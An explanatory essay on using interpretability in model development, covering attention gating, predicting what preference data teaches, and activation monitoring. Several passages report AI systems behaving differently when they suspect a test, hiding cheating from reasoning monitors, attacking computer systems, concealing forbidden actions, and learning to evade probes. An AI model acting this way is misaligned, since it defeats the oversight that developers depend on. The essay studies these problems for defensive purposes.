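Because attention weights must add up to 1, a head can't attend to nothing. When no earlier token is relevant, many heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Xiao and colleagues named this an attention sink in 2023. Sinks often occur with massive activations, a few values that are hundreds of times larger than the rest and cause rounding errors in 16-bit training.

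Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found a simple change that almost eliminates sinks, although they weren't looking for one at first. Working mainly at Alibaba's Qwen team, they compared more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention. A gate multiplies each number in $Y$, the output of some step, by a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token's activation $X$:

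$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

Here $W$ is a set of learned weights, $\sigma$ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The model can then reduce a head's output to almost zero when that output isn't useful.

The experiments compared five positions for the gate: the queries, the keys, the values, the output of each head, and the final output of the attention block. The main tests used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.54 billion are active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens. Gating the output of each head worked best. It lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 58.8% to 60.8%. A version with one gate value per head added only 1.6 million parameters and did nearly as well. Adding four experts, with 400 million parameters, lowered perplexity only to 5.964.

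Gating also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, the ordinary version diverged when the team raised the learning rate to 0.008. The gated version trained normally and finished with a slightly lower perplexity than at the lower rate. Gating helped less in a 28-layer model of the same size trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, lowering perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130.

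The team only then studied why the gate worked. They measured the largest activations and the share of attention on the first token, both averaged over layers, in several versions of the mixture-of-experts model.

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| The same, one value per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
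| The same, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the values | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| On each head's output, limited to 0.5–1 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |
| On each head's output, ignoring the input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |

Qiu and colleagues give two explanations for the gains. A head normally multiplies its input by two matrices in a row, which is no more expressive than multiplying by one, and a gate between them makes the combination more expressive. Gates that are often close to zero can also filter out irrelevant information, so the head no longer needs a sink.

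The gating results suggest that removing the attention sink isn't the main reason for the lower perplexity. The gate limited to the range 0.5–1 left the sink almost unchanged but still gave nearly half the improvement. The shared gate gave 85% of the improvement, with 30% of attention still going to the first token. The gate on the values removed most of the massive activations but not the sink, so the two problems can occur separately.

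Removing attention sinks may matter more for long documents. Qiu and colleagues took models trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and extended them to handle 128,000, using a standard method that changes how the model encodes position. Before the extension, the gated and ordinary models scored about the same at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a test of long-text abilities. After it, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model depends on sinks that no longer work properly after the change, but they have no rigorous explanation.

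Qwen found its gate by trial and error and analyzed it afterward, but Qiu and colleagues credit earlier research in which analysis led to a similar gate. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) wanted to store models with fewer bits per number, which outliers make difficult. They traced the outliers to attention heads that were learning to do nothing, and proposed a gate that would let the heads do so. They tested it on relatively small text and image models, mainly to remove outliers. Two years later, Qwen's large experiments showed that gating also made language models better. Reflection gated Beam's attention because of unusually large activations, a reason closer to Bondarenko and colleagues' than to Qwen's.

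### Would trial and error have found these changes anyway?

Qwen's gate, like SwiGLU, supports the view that developers can improve models without explanations, and AI agents are making trial and error easier.

Orgad and colleagues reply that trial and error is inefficient, and that a change found this way may not work at a larger scale or in a new domain. If researchers knew how design choices affect a model's behaviour, they could rule out many designs before training anything, which would save labour and computation.

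Qwen's experiments give a rough idea of how much compute this kind of reasoning could save. Gates on the queries, the keys and the final output barely helped. The argument about two matrices in a row explains why, since none of those gates comes between the two matrices. Someone who had made that argument before the experiments could have skipped all three runs. At 6 operations per active parameter per token, each run took about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or around 4,200 hours on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed. Skipping three runs would have saved nearly 13,000 GPU-hours, about 8% of what Hugging Face used on ablations and debugging for SmolLM3.

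That saving is useful, but it is weak evidence for the value of interpretability, because the argument about the matrices is ordinary algebra and doesn't require recording any activations. The argument is also much easier to believe now that the experiments have confirmed it. Before they ran, an argument for gating the keys might have seemed equally plausible.

Analysis has a stronger advantage over trial and error when a problem appears only at a large scale. Moonshot could watch the attention scores rise in a smaller run and test remedies there, but it could not train dozens of trillion-parameter models to see which ones failed. Experiments with Google's image model and Zeiler and Fergus's 12-day training runs were also expensive for their time, and in each case the measurement pointed to a particular part of the network. The advantage is much smaller for changes like Qwen's gate, whose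 benefits already show up in models that a company can afford to train many times.

The published successes can't show how often analysis narrows a search correctly, because researchers seldom write about a promising visualisation that led to a useless change. A team planning a search like Qwen's could check this with little extra effort. Before training, people who have studied the model's internals and experienced engineers who haven't could separately rank the candidates. The team would then run every candidate as planned and see which group's ranking would have found the best one in fewer runs.

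## Using internal analysis to choose training data and correct behaviour

Developers seem to have adopted internal analysis faster in post-training than in other parts of development. Post-training datasets are small enough to examine in full, and models often learn things from them that nobody intended. Much of the public evidence comes from Goodfire, which is building these methods into a commercial platform and so has a reason to present them favourably, though it has also published several failures.

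### What a preference dataset teaches

A preference dataset contains prompts, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen ones. Dolci, the data Ai2 published for Olmo 3's post-training, includes about 260,000 such pairs. If the chosen answers are more helpful but also contain more emojis, the model may learn to use more emojis as well as to be more helpful.

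Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe the problem using a standard result. Let $\pi_0(y|x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before preference training, and let $r$ be the answer's reward. Ideally, training would produce

$$\pi_*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, training makes it $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely relative to the other. Suppose 0.7 of that reward comes from helpfulness and 0.3 from emojis. Without the emoji part, the factor would be $e^{1.4} \approx 4.1$, and the model would have no incentive to use more emojis.

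To remove a reward for emojis, the developer has to discover that the training data contain it and then measure how large it is. Bhalla and colleagues use internal analysis for both steps. Their calculation assumes that the rewarded concepts are independent of one another, and they attribute several of their failures to that assumption.

### Predicting changes before training

The study appeared in June 2026, and Ai2 published its own account in September. Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B trained on Ai2's data, not an Olmo model. The team predicted the effects of preference training as follows:

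1. Fine-tune the model on Dolci's example answers, which is the stage before preference training, and train a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the result.
2. Run both answers in every pair through the model and record which dictionary entries are active.
3. Group entries that tend to be active together, because a dictionary often splits one behaviour into many narrow entries. Ask a language model to label the groups.
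4. Sort the pairs into topics by what appears in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen. Otherwise the next step would be circular.
5. For each topic and each group of entries, calculate how much more often the entries are active in chosen answers than in rejected ones. Subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset, which removes general patterns such as chosen answers being longer.
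6. Keep the results that have the same sign in both halves of the data, and rank them by size.

For example, suppose refusal entries are active in 20% of the chosen answers about crime fiction and 60% of the rejected ones, a difference of −40 points. In the rest of the data, the figures are 10% and 12%, a difference of −2 points. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives −38 points, so the developer should expect the model to refuse fewer requests for crime fiction after training.

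The team then trained the model and measured how its answers changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in those changes ($R^2 = 0.9$), but predictions about particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the test prompts came from Dolci and the team used the same dictionary to measure both the prediction and the outcome. It mostly confirms that preference training moves a model towards the chosen answers, which is its purpose. The prediction of weaker safeguards is more informative, because the trained model then did worse on separate tests of harmful requests.

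Sun, Conmy and Engels, who work outside Goodfire, found something similar without a dictionary in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* They compared the activation differences between the answers in each preference pair with directions representing values. From the data alone, they predicted how preference training would change the values of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, with a Spearman correlation of 0.74. Conmy and Engels also co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, so they are unlikely to favour a complicated method for its own sake.

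The analysis also found behaviours that nobody would have thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a group of prompts asking for stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The chosen answers contained the scene and the rejected ones were polite refusals, so the model learned to write such stories enthusiastically. It also learned to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions and to invent web links in answers on sensitive topics.

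Goodfire argues that a language model reading the training data would have to guess what another model will learn from it, whereas that model's own activations show which concepts it uses to process the data. This is plausible for subtle patterns. But anyone who read the fish stories together would notice what they had in common, so a language model told to sort and summarise the pairs might notice it too. A fair test would run both methods on the same dataset and count how many of the changes seen after training each had predicted.

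### Tracing a known behaviour to its examples

A developer who already knows what went wrong needs to find the training pairs that caused it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a fault in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model. Before preference training, the model refused to write false rumours about a business competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but often complied if the request also set a word limit or another formatting rule.

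The researchers collected 150 prompts that the model had refused before preference training and complied with afterward. They ran both answers to each prompt through the earlier model, subtracted the refusal's average activation from the harmful answer's, and averaged the differences into one vector. For every training pair, they then subtracted the rejected answer's average activation from the chosen answer's, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the vector's direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected answer refused.

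They then removed the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeated the preference training. On 120 new prompts, harmful answers fell by 63%, with no loss on tests of mathematics, instruction following or unnecessary refusals. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, but slightly lowered the mathematics score.

Goodfire compared this ranking with two others. In one, GPT-5-mini scored the difference in toxicity between the two answers in each pair. The other used gradients to estimate how much each pair had influenced the behaviour. Both did better than the activation vector when the team removed the smallest number of pairs, but the vector did best when the team removed 30,000.

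The vector was also cheaper to apply. Ranking the whole dataset took 12 GPU-hours, or about 30 dollars, compared with about 320 dollars for the gradient method and 500 dollars for GPT-5-mini. These figures leave out the cost of building the vector. To find suitable prompts, the team started with 8,000 and sampled 100 answers to each, with and without the formatting rule, from the model before and after preference training. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers, which would have cost about 2,100 dollars at the rate of 500 dollars for the 756,000 answers in the training data. A developer could probably manage with far fewer answers, but for a single investigation the vector may not be cheaper overall.

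The largest reduction came from a much cruder filter. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and the vector ranked the data from four of them as the most harmful. Removing all the answers from those four models reduced the behaviour by 84%, with no drop in the mathematics score. The vector helped identify the harmful sources, but a developer could also have compared all 20 using a small sample and an ordinary toxicity classifier.

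### Testing the fixes

Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of stopping a model from learning unwanted traits from its preference data. They first planted faults whose causes they knew. In one case, they rewrote 5% of the data to mention goblins, and the trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. Their fixes greatly reduced this and four other planted traits, such as overconfidence, although deleting individual tokens worked less well for traits spread across a whole answer.

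In the more realistic test, the team tried to repair the safeguards that Dolci had weakened. They used four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two of them from the Olmo family. For the largest model, they used Tülu 3, another Ai2 dataset, instead of Dolci. Preference training had raised general ability but made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. It also made them refuse fewer harmless ones, which is an improvement, so a good fix had to restore only the refusals of harmful requests.

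| Fix | What the developer does during training | Effect on the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes examples that teach the behaviour | Can block the behaviour, but can't make the model safer than the remaining data allow |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, then drops it after training, so that the model attributes the behaviour to the instruction | No consistent improvement |
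| Activation steering | Adds a direction to the activations | Poor when applied to chosen answers, better when applied to rejected ones |
| Reward shaping | Subtracts a concept's score from the reward, or adds it | The most consistent improvement |

With reward shaping, the models refused more harmful requests and kept much of the general ability they had gained from preference training. The developer could also control how strong the effect was by changing the weight on the concept's score. The loss of general ability is clearest in a separate experiment in which the team made a model more playful. As they increased the weight, the answers became steadily more playful and general ability fell at a roughly constant rate.

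Fixing one behaviour often changed others. The team tried to reduce bold text, tables, emojis, dashes and horizontal rules one at a time, counting each with a simple text search. Most methods reduced all five whichever one they targeted because, for example, a probe trained to detect bold text responded to heavy formatting in general. Entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary were more precise but had a weaker effect overall. This is one of the few comparisons in which a sparse autoencoder has an advantage over a linear probe, and it matters only to a developer who wants to remove one kind of formatting and keep others.

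The fixes worked worst on the behaviours that only this analysis would have found. For the physics flattery, the fish stories, the invented links and a tendency to recognise benchmark questions, the best fix reduced the behaviour on average, but the effect was statistically significant only for the links. Removing the fish stories with a text search didn't stop the model from learning to write them. The team then found a much larger group of similar stories in the data for the previous training stage. Predicting these behaviours therefore works better than fixing them, and a developer who finds a strange group of pairs may still have to rewrite the data by hand.

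### Persona vectors

Goodfire's tracing method builds on *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic's research programme by Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues. The researchers score training data by its expected effect on a model's character. They start with a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and prompt the model to show the trait in some answers and avoid it in others. The trait's vector is the difference in average activation between the two sets of answers.

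To score a dataset, they compare its answers with the ones the model would have given itself. If $h(x,y)$ is the average activation for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y'$ is the model's own answer, and $v$ is the trait's vector scaled to length 1, the score for $n$ examples is

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,y_i')\big)\cdot v$$

Suppose the answers in a dataset average 2.1 along the sycophancy vector. If the model's own answers to the same prompts average 2.0, training on the data should change the model little. If they average 0.6, training will probably make the model more sycophantic. Without this comparison, a developer might discard data only because its prompts draw flattery from any model.

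Generating an answer to every prompt takes the most computation. Preference data already contain a second answer for comparison, so Goodfire could skip this step. Chen and colleagues found that their score flagged some examples that a language model had judged harmless. For instance, the score linked some romantic role-play to sycophancy, and answers to vague questions encouraged the model to make things up.

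They also used the vectors during training, in a method they call preventative steering. They push the activations towards the unwanted trait while the model learns from the data, so its weights don't have to change to produce the trait, and stop pushing after training. This reduced the unwanted traits and damaged general ability less than steering the finished model away from those traits. Bhalla and colleagues had more difficulty when they reversed the idea to strengthen refusals, which suggests that the details of the method matter a good deal.

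### What laboratories have done and what they plan

Anthropic used steering in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. The model often said it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might not have continued in real use. Researchers found directions in its activations associated with this suspicion. When they repeated the tests with those directions suppressed, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Nanda names this work as one of the case studies that influenced his team's change of approach.

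More realistic test scenarios might have helped too, but they can't show whether a model has a suspicion it doesn't express. As a control, a developer who copies the test should also steer with random directions of the same size, as when checking a probe's direction. Here, internal analysis improved the evidence for a release decision without changing the model.

Anthropic has since moved its interpretability research closer to this kind of work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to focus on fully explaining how networks work, and now prefers research likely to affect safety work within 18 months. The new priorities include monitoring a model's activations for misaligned behaviour that is not stated in its output, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

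One reason for the shift is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is a series of incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic has published investigations of some of these. Lindsey adds that alignment training often generalises poorly, so the team also wants to predict what a given kind of training will do.

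The published investigations show that Anthropic already uses internal analysis to explain failures. The update otherwise only states priorities, and it doesn't show that the new monitoring catches problems other methods miss.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI says, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), that Goodfire will place interpretability researchers there to monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will publish findings as the work proceeds.

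This is a plan, with no results yet. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work rather than independent evaluation, and objects that the assessors get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The first complaint matters less for routine development, because contract work on live training runs is close to what a developer would need and would test whether the methods work outside Goodfire's own experiments.

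### Training directly on internal measurements

A developer who can measure an unwanted behaviour inside a model could also reward the model for lowering the measurement. Goodfire supports guiding training this way, arguing that developers understand so little of what their models learn that training is "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket". Internal measurements are most attractive when outputs are hard to grade. For example, checking every claim in a long answer takes a lot of work, but a probe can quickly estimate the model's uncertainty about each one.

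A model trained to lower an internal measurement may learn to do so without changing its behaviour. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. The first is high when the model is guessing, and the next layer uses it to choose a confident tone. A penalty on the first number could teach the model to guess less, or to move the information into the second number, where the next layer can still read it. The penalty disappears in both cases, but if the information has only moved, the model guesses as often as before and the developer's probe no longer detects it.

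In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing in its reasoning about plans to cheat on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat without mentioning them. Bhalla and colleagues' steering experiment is closer to internal analysis because it involved activations. To make a model learn to refuse more, they steered it away from refusal while it trained on the chosen answers, so that its weights would have to compensate. After training, the same vector had less effect on refusals. A vector recomputed from the trained model was also weaker than normal, though by less. They suspect that training bypassed the intervention because the data taught the model to comply.

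Reward shaping in the same study, however, improved refusals without weakening the refusal vector in this way. Goodfire also used features as rewards in reinforcement learning. It trained Gemma 3 12B to correct or withdraw doubtful claims, using probes to judge them, and reported that the resulting model was 58% less likely to hallucinate and kept its scores on standard benchmarks.

Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, explains how that experiment was designed to avoid the problem. The probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, so training could not change the activations it read, and the model could raise its reward only by changing its text. This removes the worst risk, but the model could still learn to write false claims in a style that the probe fails to detect, as it could with any imperfect grader. Balsam and McGrath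 agree that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet.

Using an internal measurement, such as a probe's score, to choose training data puts much less optimization pressure on the measurement than using it as a reward. The model never receives the score, and the developer can only select from existing examples. The measurement can still gradually become unreliable if a developer filters and retrains until the probe detects nothing, because the remaining data will be whatever the probe misses.

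A reasonable precaution is to train a second probe on different examples and use it only for checking. If only the first probe's readings improve, the model has probably learned to change those readings rather than its behaviour. The developer also needs a check that uses no activations, such as having people verify a sample of claims. These precautions will matter more if laboratories come to depend on activations for monitoring, as Lindsey expects, because they would then have fewer other ways to detect problems if the measurement became unreliable.

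### Why developers adopted it here first

Failures in post-training can do serious harm. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders talked to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. People investigating a breach need to know why it happened, which a better benchmark score doesn't explain.

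OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in important ways that the company's existing output tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, then wrote new tests, improved the training and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. A developer can do all of that without looking at activations, so the episode shows a need that internal analysis might meet, but doesn't show that internal analysis was necessary.

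Finding a cause by retraining can be expensive, depending on the model's size. Preference training takes about four times as much computation as scoring the same data, because it adds a backward pass and runs a copy of the original model. By that estimate, repeating preference training for OLMo 2 7B would take about 48 GPU-hours. A developer could retrain the model 20 times, leaving out a different one of the 20 sources each time, for about 960 GPU-hours, or 2,400 dollars. This would test each source's effect more directly than using a vector. Repeating all of Olmo 3 32B's post-training 20 times would take over 4 million GPU-hours if each run occupied the full cluster for nine days. Internal analysis therefore saves the most on large models and long training stages, which are what the leading laboratories work on.

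Preference data also suit these methods unusually well. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, and the developer prefers one, so subtracting their activations gives a useful direction without extra labelling. Pretraining text has no such pairs, so a developer comparing two mixtures of web pages this way would first have to decide which activations to subtract from which.
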